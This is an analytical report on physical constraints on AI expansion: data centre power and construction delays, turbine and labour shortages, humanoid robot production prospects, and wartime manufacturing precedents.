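Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, which show when builders clear land, finish roofs and install cooling. Permits add details such as the number of backup generators. To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and uses

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is needed because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the number and size of the fans, and the water flow in a permit implied almost exactly the same amount.

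When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI can use it to make a better estimate of a data centre's power. SpaceXAI disclosed that its first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 chips, whose servers drew 210 megawatts. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives a total of 239 megawatts.

Power is harder to estimate at some sites. The cooling model doesn't work at Amazon's New Carlisle site because Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans. Epoch AI once assumed the wrong cooling type for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

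The dataset has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI covered 86 sites with about 44%, and by early December it estimated its share at 46%, with a range of 30–79%. The latest count is 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Most are large and in the United States, so the data are much less informative about small data centres or other countries.

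### The record for a single site

Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This trend is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied them randomly to allow for errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months.

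The largest site has therefore grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. It has also exceeded the trend reported in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems doubled roughly every year, which would mean a 9-gigawatt site by 2030, and concluded that power would probably be the main constraint on further growth.

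In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, because the next big projects were not far enough along. The next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, for example, were at an early stage in May 2026. Earlier buildings there took 22 months from a similar point, so Epoch AI expects the new ones in March 2028.

Colossus 2 was also ahead of schedule in June, when its 1.1 million H100-equivalents put it about a third above the trend line. By late November it had grown to 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI, almost exactly on the line. So the pause hasn't really begun. The pause should become visible after February 2027, when Colossus 2 is due to reach 1.8 million, and last until a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaches 3.5 million in November 2027.

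Much of that later jump would come from better chips. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with about 1.7 gigawatts, or 2.2 million per gigawatt, compared with 1.2 million per gigawatt at Colossus 2. The largest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2.263 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If it opens on time and no larger site has opened by then, the power capacity of the largest site will have grown since June 2026 at a rate of only one doubling every 18 months.

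Slower growth in the size of the largest data centre would matter most to developers who want to train one model at one site. It is a weaker guide to total supply, because companies can build more sites of the same size.

### The delay between sale and use

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two.

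The gap is large because so many of the chips are new. If sales and the stock both grow by a factor of g a year, and chips take L years to come into use,

share of chips in operation = g^(−L)

With g = 2.5, a one-quarter delay means that 80% of all chips ever sold are in operation, and a two-quarter delay means that 63% are. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the figures would be 90% and 82%. Millions of uninstalled chips are therefore normal in a fast-growing industry, even when every building is ready on time. A lengthening delay would be better evidence of a building shortage than the number of uninstalled chips.

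At least one large buyer has become faster at installing chips. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. But the full delay from Nvidia's recorded sale to the end of installation can be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale before a cloud company receives anything, for example when it sells chips to a server maker.

Installation also involves a lot of testing and repair. Patel says around 15% of Blackwell chips have to be removed from their servers after installation, then either plugged back in or sent back for repair. Some cloud companies take six months to get their chips working. That is a tenth of a five-year working life, and probably the most valuable tenth, because no better chips are available yet.

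### Can money solve the power problem?

Patel argues that electricity is much easier to produce than chips. Only three companies make the large combined-cycle gas turbines that power companies prefer, which are efficient because they use waste heat to generate more electricity. But SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. Developers can also use converted aircraft engines, diesel-type engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Nebius is using ship engines to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. Patel expects about half of the data centre capacity added towards the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

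Patel also thinks the existing grid has spare capacity. Utilities size it for the hottest days of the year, so about 20% of it sits idle most of the time. With enough batteries or backup plants to cover those peaks, data centres could use that idle capacity, about 200 gigawatts in the United States. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

On-site power can work well. In Memphis, generators let the Colossus 1 data centre run while it waited for grid power. It started up in September 2024, four months after its first mobile generators arrived, according to the energy data company Cleanview. By May 2025 it was getting 150 megawatts from the grid and had asked for another 150.

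Some companies may be unable to copy this. SpaceXAI rented many of its turbines from Solaris, whose fleet totalled only 600 megawatts. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* found that SpaceXAI accounted for about 400 megawatts of that fleet and 67% of Solaris's order book. A company that arrives later has to find another supplier or wait for new turbines.

SpaceXAI also used temporary turbines while it waited for permission to build a permanent plant. Its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* reports that regulators took more than seven months to review its application for 41 permanent turbines with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. The company has agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. Colossus 1 originally had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. Other developers may not be allowed to exceed their permits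 in this way.

SpaceXAI is the fastest builder, but Amazon and Microsoft are adding more capacity. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in twelve months, Microsoft added 2, and SpaceXAI added about 1.

### What on-site power costs

A gigawatt of IT power needs more than a gigawatt of generators. Patel adds 20–30% for cooling and losses, and American grid planners want about 20% in reserve. Taking the higher figure,

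generating capacity = 1 GW × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 1.56 GW

Combined-cycle plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers could pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt for other equipment. At those prices, the generators for a gigawatt data centre would cost between $2.3 billion and $5.5 billion. This would add 6–14% to the cost of the data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at $38 billion, including $12 billion for construction.

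Choosing the most expensive generators over the cheapest adds $3.1 billion. Patel reaches a similar figure by estimating that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. A gigawatt can power 690,000 H100s, so the extra ten cents an hour comes to $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing rents for roughly $10 billion a year. At that rate, the expensive generators would pay for themselves if they let a site open four months earlier, ignoring the site's other running costs. That is a strong argument for on-site power when a grid connection can take years. Most sites still connect to the grid eventually and can then keep their generators as backup.

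### Are there enough turbines?

Expansion depends on whether manufacturers can make the equipment, as well as on its cost. Like the projection for lithography tools, the table starts from Patel's 20 gigawatts and assumes 70% growth a year. It also assumes that each gigawatt needs 1.56 gigawatts of generators, and that half of this capacity is on site.

| Year | New IT power | Generating capacity needed | On-site half |
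|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 31 GW | 16 GW |
| 2027 | 34 GW | 53 GW | 27 GW |
| 2028 | 58 GW | 90 GW | 45 GW |
| 2029 | 98 GW | 153 GW | 77 GW |
| 2030 | 167 GW | 260 GW | 130 GW |

Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three big turbine makers could produce 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. Utilities around the world also need those turbines. From 2029, on-site generation in America alone would require more than 60 gigawatts a year, so engines, fuel cells and solar power would have to provide a large share of it.

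Some generating equipment already has a long waiting list. In March 2026 Patel said Google was paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. According to his interviewer, Elon Musk had found that the blades for one type of turbine were sold out beyond 2030. Patel replied that there were many other ways to generate electricity, and that developers could accept less efficient ones. He is probably right for the next two years. But by 2030 the other technologies would have to expand enormously, and spare grid capacity can be used only once.

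### Electricians and neighbours

Patel takes the shortage of workers more seriously, calling it a "humongous constraint". About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at its peak, or roughly 4,200 per gigawatt. If every gigawatt needed that many for a year, 20 gigawatts would take 83,000 people and the table's 58 gigawatts for 2028 would take 240,000. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because a site doesn't employ its peak workforce all year. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, most of whom already have other work.

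Patel says electricians' wages may double or triple again, which should attract newcomers, but they need training. He expects factory-built sections to help more. Workers would connect a whole row of servers that arrived with its power, cooling and network cables in place, instead of wiring racks one by one. To build 58 gigawatts a year with a workforce that can build 20, the industry would have to cut labour per gigawatt by about two thirds.

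Money is least effective against local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank is building a Stargate site, has banned further data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and residents have also opposed a site in Michigan. By November, energy analysts at Orennia estimated that the midterm elections had put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). The three most exposed states were Ohio, Georgia and Texas, where Patel had thought in March that developers could go to avoid much of the red tape.

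Those 191 gigawatts would take almost ten years to build at Patel's rate for 2026. Many of the projects would probably never have opened anyway, so the figure mostly measures how much planned capacity politics could affect.

### How many projects are late?

Patrizio (2026) reported in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, that up to half of the data centre capacity due in 2026 could be late. POWER Orlando's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) claims that nearly half of all planned US projects face delays because of power, equipment and regulation, but this is weak evidence because the claim comes from ProLift, a rigging company with services to sell. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online.

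These figures don't mean that half of the expected computing power will be missing, because plans include projects without land, money or a customer, and a delay can last from a month to several years. Even a cancelled deal doesn't always stop construction. When OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took it over.

Sites already under construction are a better test. The table compares what Epoch AI expected in June 2026 with its latest estimates for seven large sites that were due to grow by the end of November.

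| Site | Expected in June (H100-equivalents) | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | 1.1 million in June, 1.48 million in November |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by November | 1.02 million in November |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million by mid-June | 0.77 million in November |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million by late June | 0.82 million in October |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.0 million by October | 0.77 million in November |
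| Amazon Madison, Mississippi | 0.51 million by September | 0.21 million, rising to 0.30 million in March 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million by mid-November | Below 0.77 million in November |

Four of the seven sites were late or smaller than expected, which fits the claim that about half of projects slip. But together the seven had 82–95% of the computing power that Epoch AI had expected, partly because Colossus 2 was ahead of expectations. With demand growing 2.5-fold a year, this shortfall amounts to a delay of one to three months. Some of the differences may come from better measurements. At Madison, for instance, Epoch AI revised its dates after seeing how long similar Amazon buildings took.

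Rich companies own these seven sites or are their customers. Smaller developers probably do worse, because turbine makers and electricians can choose whom to serve first. Martucci reports that shortages and local opposition now threaten even big technology companies' projects, and that developers are turning to technologies they once considered too unwieldy. Developers are also becoming more flexible about when they draw power, which makes a grid connection easier to get.

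### China and the Gulf

Slow construction doesn't explain why Chinese sites are much smaller. A data centre in Inner Mongolia that VNET runs for ByteDance grew from 38 megawatts to 221 between August and December 2025. China also adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States.

China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. Huawei's Horinger site, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in early November. By February 2026 it already had 150 megawatts, or 16% of Colossus 2's electrical power, so Huawei gets less than half as much computing from each watt. Plentiful electricity makes this inefficiency easier to tolerate, but it can't make up for the shortage of chips.

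The Emirati company G42 is building a Stargate site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028, more than the planned size of Colossus 2. The first stage would open about 18 months after the site's first entry in the dataset, close to the 16 months at New Carlisle. One project can't show whether the Gulf builds faster or slower than America, where Patel says over 70% of AI data centres still are. The Gulf needs American chips, so ready buildings and cheap gas wouldn't be enough if the US government restricted exports.

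### Are chips waiting for buildings?

In March, Patel said that several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, were delivering less capacity than promised because of data centre delays. Microsoft's suppliers were late again in October. Customers had already bought almost all the capacity due to open, so each delay left some customers short of computing power.

Across the industry, though, chips still seem to be scarcer than buildings in late 2026. TSMC and the memory makers can't meet demand, even though TSMC checks whether its customers' sites will be ready. If chips were piling up for lack of power, buyers would have good reason to postpone orders. When one site is late, its owner can often send the chips to another, so they sit idle for long only if all the sites are full.

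This could change by 2028. The Cedar Rapids, Hyperion and New Carlisle projects all have large stages due between late 2027 and early 2028, and a few months' delay at each would leave many chips with nowhere to be installed. A new site that takes as long as New Carlisle did would have to break ground by early 2027 to run its first chips in mid-2028. TSMC's extra fab in Tainan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028.

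## Whether robot production can grow as fast as hoped

Data centre builders are short of electricians, and fabs need people to install and adjust their machines. Robots could eventually do some of this work. Most hopes rest on humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, because they could use tools and buildings made for people. But companies shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, and few of them seem to do factory work.

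### How many robots factories make now

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). These are mostly mechanical arms that repeat a few tasks, such as welding or moving parts. The number in use rose 9% to 5 million. At that rate it would double in about eight years. The United States installed only 38,000 of the new robots, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

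Humanoid production is much smaller but growing much faster. Estimates of output for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
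| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | China | Over 40,000 |

The first three figures come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and the last from 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The sources may define "humanoid" differently, for example in whether they include robots with arms and wheels. The counts all show that China dominates, as does TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

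Counterpoint's figures are the most useful for measuring growth because they also cover the third quarter. Shipments in the first half were almost four times those of a year earlier, which implies fewer than 6,000 in the first half of 2025. Another 16,000 robots were shipped between July and September, bringing the nine-month total for 2026 to over 38,000, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The Chinese companies AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech shipped about three quarters of the third-quarter total. If the fourth quarter is similar, shipments for the year will reach about 55,000, less than a tenth of the number of industrial robots.

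AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Tesla has far larger plans but has delivered no robots to outside customers. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Tesla built several hundred of its Optimus humanoids a week in August, up from a few dozen in the second quarter. Tesla keeps most of them for testing and training. Counterpoint's figures include only about 2,400 robots from all makers outside the top five in the third quarter, so they probably exclude most of Tesla's.

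Tesla published no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue in its third-quarter results (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The often-quoted figure of one million robots a year is the production line's design capacity.

### Todd's route to a billion robots a year

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated how quickly production could grow if robots became good enough to replace people in many physical jobs. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reasons as follows:

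1. Makers produce perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year, at about $100,000 each.
2. Costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which brings the cost to about $10,000.
3. A humanoid needs only about 10% as much material as a car, so the cost could eventually fall to $1,000. Todd doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay expensive.
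4. Car factories could switch to robots and make about a billion a year, perhaps in under five years.

The arithmetic in the second step is right, since 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or $10,700 per robot. But a thousandfold increase gives 10 million robots a year, and reaching a billion a year would take nearly seven more doublings. By then the learning rate alone would cut the cost to about $2,500 per robot, close to the $2,000 that Todd estimates by comparing materials.

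Todd bases the fourth step on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1,500 kilograms, and a robot weighs about 80. If a factory could turn out half as much weight in robots as it did in cars,

robots per year = 90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million

This is close enough to a billion for a rough estimate, but reaching it would require converting every car factory in the world. Converting a tenth of them would give 84 million robots a year.

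The starting figures are now out of date. Annual output is about 55,000 robots, not 10,000, and prices are lower. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $300 million, or $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped, though some of that revenue may have come from other products. From $31,000, a 20% learning rate would bring the price to $10,000 at just under 2 million robots a year, well before Todd's 10 million. This comparison overstates progress if AgiBot's robots are simpler than the ones Todd had in mind.

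The table shows roughly when annual output would reach different levels, starting from 55,000 in 2026.

| Growth in annual output | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | 2037 | 2046 | 2055 | 2063 |
| 2 times a year | 2030 | 2034 | 2037 | 2040 |
| 4 times a year | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 7 times a year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

Todd notes that many large companies have sustained growth of around 30% a year, and that Tesla has had many years in which its car output more than doubled. Humanoid shipments recently grew almost fourfold in a year, but their growth may be slowing. Shipments in the third quarter were 45% above the average of the first two, a pace equivalent to growing about 2.7-fold a year.

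A billion robots in 2031 would therefore require much faster growth than today's, sustained while the industry became 18,000 times as large. Todd accepts that the expansion could take far longer without car factories. He also guesses that superintelligent AI could help the industry expand two to ten times faster than past industries did, but nobody can test that yet.

### What Tesla kept from its car lines

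Todd cites American car makers' switch to aircraft and tanks during the Second World War as a precedent for converting car factories to make robots. Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is now a direct test of this. The company stopped making its Model S and Model X there in May 2026 to free the space for its Optimus robot.

Tesla kept little of the old equipment. Workers removed both assembly lines in 46 days, including the robot arms, the conveyor belts and the concrete pits beneath them, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). Tesla kept many of the workers and the building, which saved construction time, but it still had to obtain most of the new production machinery.

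Space doesn't seem to be the problem. Tesla made about 46,000 cars of its less common models in the year to June 2026, including the Cybertruck, which it builds in Texas, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). By Todd's weight calculation, that output is equivalent to about 430,000 robots. Tesla designed the new line to make more than twice as many, although the old lines may have had a lot of spare capacity.

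The schedule has held up better for construction than for output.

| Plan | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | Missed |
| End Model S and X production in the second quarter of 2026 and convert the lines | Last cars in May |
| Start small-scale production in late July or August 2026 | Several hundred robots a week in August |
| Reach more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Not yet known |
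| Reach 20,000 a week, or a million a year | At least another year, as of October 2026 |
| Start production at a second factory, in Texas, around summer 2027 | Under construction |

Electrek reports the missed 2025 target, and MarketBeat (2026) describes the conversion plan Tesla announced in January. The Information cites managers for the target of 1,000 a week.

In October Elon Musk said that most of the Fremont line was in place but parts of the robot's design were still changing (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If the line made 400 robots a week in August 2026, output would have to double about every 11 weeks to reach 20,000 a week in October 2027. Even then, full production would come 17 months after the last cars were built.

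Tesla has the advantage of a single owner, a ready building and experienced staff. Most other car makers would first have to design or license a robot. They could all convert their plants at the same time, so a conversion time of 17 months per plant does not by itself rule out Todd's five years. But a billion robots a year would take a thousand lines the size of Fremont's, and they would all need many of the same parts.

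Musk expects those parts to cause the most trouble. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. For Optimus, he told investors on the July call, "there is no supply chain" (Tesla, 2026). Tesla has to develop a supplier for each part or make it in-house. Musk expects a long initial period of slow production growth because everything in the robot is new.

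Comparing cars and humanoid robots by weight also misses how different they are. Much of a car's weight is pressed or cast metal, and small errors in a body panel or seat rarely stop the car from working. A humanoid's weight is mostly motors, gears, batteries and the frame that holds them. Small gaps between gear teeth add up along an arm, so the hand can miss its target by much more than the error in any one joint.

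Simple humanoids will probably take less than 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production, though ones with human-like hands might take that long. The 20-year estimate comes from a reader's comment on Todd's post, which concluded that robots are closer to surgical robots or chipmaking equipment than to cars. The comment makes a good point about precision and calibration, but it assumes a robot with 240 independent movements, several times as many as current humanoids have. Tesla and AgiBot also already make too many robots to be building them by hand in laboratories.

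### The parts that could run short

Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and the scarcest one limits how fast the robot can be produced. Suppose each part is available and free of faults 99.99% of the time, independently of the others. All 10,000 are then ready at once only about 37% of the time (0.9999^10,000). Stockpiling parts helps, unless a design change makes the stock useless.

Known supplier capacity gives a rough idea of which parts would run short first. The table assumes each robot has 14 joints with precision gears, 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, a battery that lasts an eight-hour shift and one processor half the size of the largest printable chip.

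| Part | Needed for 1 million robots a year | Compared with existing supply | For 1 billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision gears | 14 million | About 4 times what new industrial robots use | About 4,000 times |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3,000 tonnes | About 1% of world output | About 12 times world output |
| Batteries | 2.4 GWh | 6% of Tesla's capacity for one cell type in Texas | 60 times that capacity |
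| Processor wafers | 8,300 | 0.4% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output | About 4 times that output |

Gears look like the biggest obstacle to making a million robots a year. Each powered joint needs an actuator, which combines a motor, sensors and usually a gearbox that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Industrial arms use similar gears, typically in about six joints, so building 600,000 arms a year takes three to four million gears. Some humanoids use simpler gears that more suppliers can make, but give up some precision or strength.

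Other joints push and pull in a straight line, using screws whose threads must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. Grinding these threads is slow, and new grinding machines take time to arrive. Zeiss's mirrors present a similar problem, but far more companies know how to make gears and screws, so their output should be easier to expand.

The hand is harder still, because it packs many small joints into little space. Tesla's engineers say it is one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with custom gears that may not be reliable enough. Musk says the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, since they can't heal as skin does. The Information also reported misaligned parts on the assembly line, suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes, and fragile hands, a problem that more factories would not solve.

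Export controls are a more immediate risk to the supply of magnets for robots than a lack of manufacturing capacity. The world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes a year of the strong rare-earth magnets used in compact motors, about nine tenths of it in China. A million robots would need only a small share of that, but Chinese export controls could still stop production at an American factory.

Batteries should be easier to supply. Todd puts Optimus's power use at 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour shift takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of an electric car's battery. Tesla can make more than 40 gigawatt-hours of one type of cell a year in Texas. But it says battery packs are the main limit on its car production, so at first robots would compete with cars for batteries.

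Cameras are cheap because phones use billions of them. Sensors that measure touch and force in a robot's fingertip are much less common, and Todd mentions one type of sensor as a possible bottleneck.

The onboard processor matters most for the wider question, because it comes from the same fabs as AI chips. Tesla plans to put its AI5 chip into Optimus around April 2027. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) gives the AI5 about ten times the computing power of the current AI4. Musk says that without Terafab, Tesla won't have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus. On the table's assumptions, such a shortfall is unlikely at a million robots a year. The second factory's long-term target of 10 million, which StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) also reports, would take 83,000 wafers, or 4% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. By Patel's figures, 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity needs the same number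 of wafers, which would be hard to get during a shortage.

Making a million robots a year looks achievable if gear makers expand several-fold and someone develops a durable robot hand. Making a billion a year would require new supply chains for almost everything, even if car factories were ready to build them.

### Who has work for humanoids?

Robot makers will build this capacity only if they expect to sell the robots. Todd assumes that robots can replace workers, which would make demand enormous, but expects lower demand if they perform badly. A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance raises that to about 80 cents, and electricity adds 3 cents.

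A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. Musk says Tesla still has to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. A $31,000 robot that lasted three years of continuous work would cost $1.20 an hour before maintenance. If it lasted a month, it would cost $42 an hour, about twice what an American manual worker earns.

Supervision matters as much. Suppose a robot does a fraction p of a person's work, each supervisor looks after n robots, and workers and supervisors both earn $20 an hour. Before hardware costs,

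value of the robot per hour = $20 × (p − 1/n)

A robot that works at half a person's speed is worth nothing if one person has to watch every two robots, but $9 an hour if one person can watch 20. Better software could therefore turn a worthless robot into one that pays for itself within months, without any change to the factory that makes it.

In 2026, most humanoids had probably not yet crossed that line. Musk said in July that no humanoid could do general tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He has an interest in playing down his competitors, but the evidence from Tesla is no better. In January he admitted that no Optimus robot was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Lambert reports that by September some were working there, but only on specific programmed tasks in closely supervised areas. Tesla doesn't plan to sell the version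 it is building now, because the commercial one has to meet stricter durability standards.

Chinese makers have customers, but mostly for work outside factories. Robots that serve the public in places such as amusement parks and shops accounted for most of the growth in third-quarter shipments, according to Counterpoint figures in 第一财经's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). One AgiBot robot performs tea ceremonies at a theme park in Zhuhai. Such robots can earn money by attracting visitors even if they are slow. According to 廖, leading Chinese makers are putting robots on trial lines in factories, a step before regular work.

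These sales still help later production by giving suppliers of motors and gears a reason to expand. But they are weak evidence that humanoids will soon build chip factories, and a market based on novelty could shrink once visitors get used to the robots.

Companies buy robots readily once the robots do a job well, as they have in warehouses. Companies worldwide bought 117,000 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to IFR, about three times the number of humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these robots don't need hands or legs. Humanoids have to compete with such specialised machines as well as with people, so they will do best where the work changes too often for a specialised machine.

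Production doesn't have to wait entirely for software, because developers need robots to improve the software. Tesla's cars collect data for self-driving, but it has no large fleet of robots doing the same. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They would learn first from recordings of people, then from their own successes and failures. Building them would take six months to a year at 400 robots a week, but no more than a week at the Fremont line's full rate, so training alone can't justify a factory of that size.

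Tesla is building the factory anyway. Optimus brings in no separate revenue yet, so Tesla has to fund much of the factory from its car business. Tesla's operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter, and it cut its 2026 capital expenditure plan from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion. A smaller company would find it hard to fund such a factory before its robots could do paid work.

Musk expects to solve the remaining problems and start deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. On 3 December he told shareholders that a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Given Tesla's record, robots that do varied work with little supervision seem more likely to arrive in 2028 or later.

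If output doubles every year from 2026, makers will have shipped about 385,000 humanoids by the end of 2028, and if it quadruples, more than a million. Building data centres in America might require around 240,000 construction workers that year. The number of robots would therefore matter less for this work than whether any of them could do an electrician's job.

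## What earlier industrial expansions show

Todd's case for fast robot production relies on the example of American car makers in the Second World War, while people who doubt AI spending tend to cite railways and telecom networks. Both sides can easily pick examples that suit their argument. It is fairer to compare every case on the same measures, which here are annual output, growth in the fastest year and average growth over five years.

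### American aircraft and ships, 1939 to 1944

The wartime expansions were the fastest on record for complicated machines.

| United States output | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | About 2,000 | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 |
| Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 8.09 | 19.27 | 16.30 |

The aircraft numbers from 1940 onwards come from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*, and the ship numbers from the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). Deadweight tonnage is the weight of cargo, fuel and supplies that a ship can carry.

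Aircraft production and shipbuilding both grew about 48-fold in five years, an average of 2.2-fold a year. Aircraft production grew fairly steadily at first, and its fastest growth was 3.2-fold in 1941. Shipbuilding grew sevenfold in 1942, then its growth slowed sharply. Tonnage fell in 1944 because the yards switched to military vessels, which carry little cargo for their size.

Aircraft also became much bigger. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, measured output by the weight of the airframes and spare parts that factories delivered. That weight rose 3.5-fold in 1942 and 2.4-fold in 1943, while the number of planes rose only 2.5-fold and 1.8-fold. Over the five years from 1939, output by weight grew about 2.3-fold a year. Similarly, the combined computing power of AI chips grows much faster than their number.

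### Kokotajlo's reading of the war

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, looked briefly at the wartime data in a reply to Todd. He thought output of combat aircraft had risen about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year.

The monthly figures mostly support him. Factories delivered 142 bombers and fighters in January 1940 and 1,256 in December 1941, almost nine times as many. December output then grew 2.3-fold in 1942 and 2.1-fold in 1943. The tenfold rise took two years rather than one, and the doubling lasted only two more years before output fell by 13% in 1944.

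His conclusion from this is harder to defend. He suggested that if a country treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a war, output might rise from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. That is a 100,000-fold increase, or tenfold every year, whereas aircraft output grew 48-fold. Todd replied that production during the war hadn't grown that fast. If humanoid output grew at the same rate as aircraft output did, it would rise from about 55,000 in 2026 to 2.6 million in 2031.

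Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to speed this up several times over, and no wartime figure can confirm or refute that.

### How long the factories took

American aircraft production grew more gradually than the yearly totals make it appear. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, the United States took no further decisive steps to rearm in the eight months between the German attacks on Poland and France. But British and French orders had already started to pay for new factory space, and American aircraft makers roughly tripled their workforce between 1938 and 1940. Output peaked in March 1944, four and a half years after the war began.

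Ford, one of the world's best manufacturers but new to building bombers, took about three years to go from an empty site to full output at its Willow Run plant in Michigan. It broke ground in spring 1941 and delivered 24 complete B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. That matches the lower end of the three to five years that TSMC gives for a new fab. By 1944, the Army increasingly wanted the larger B-29.

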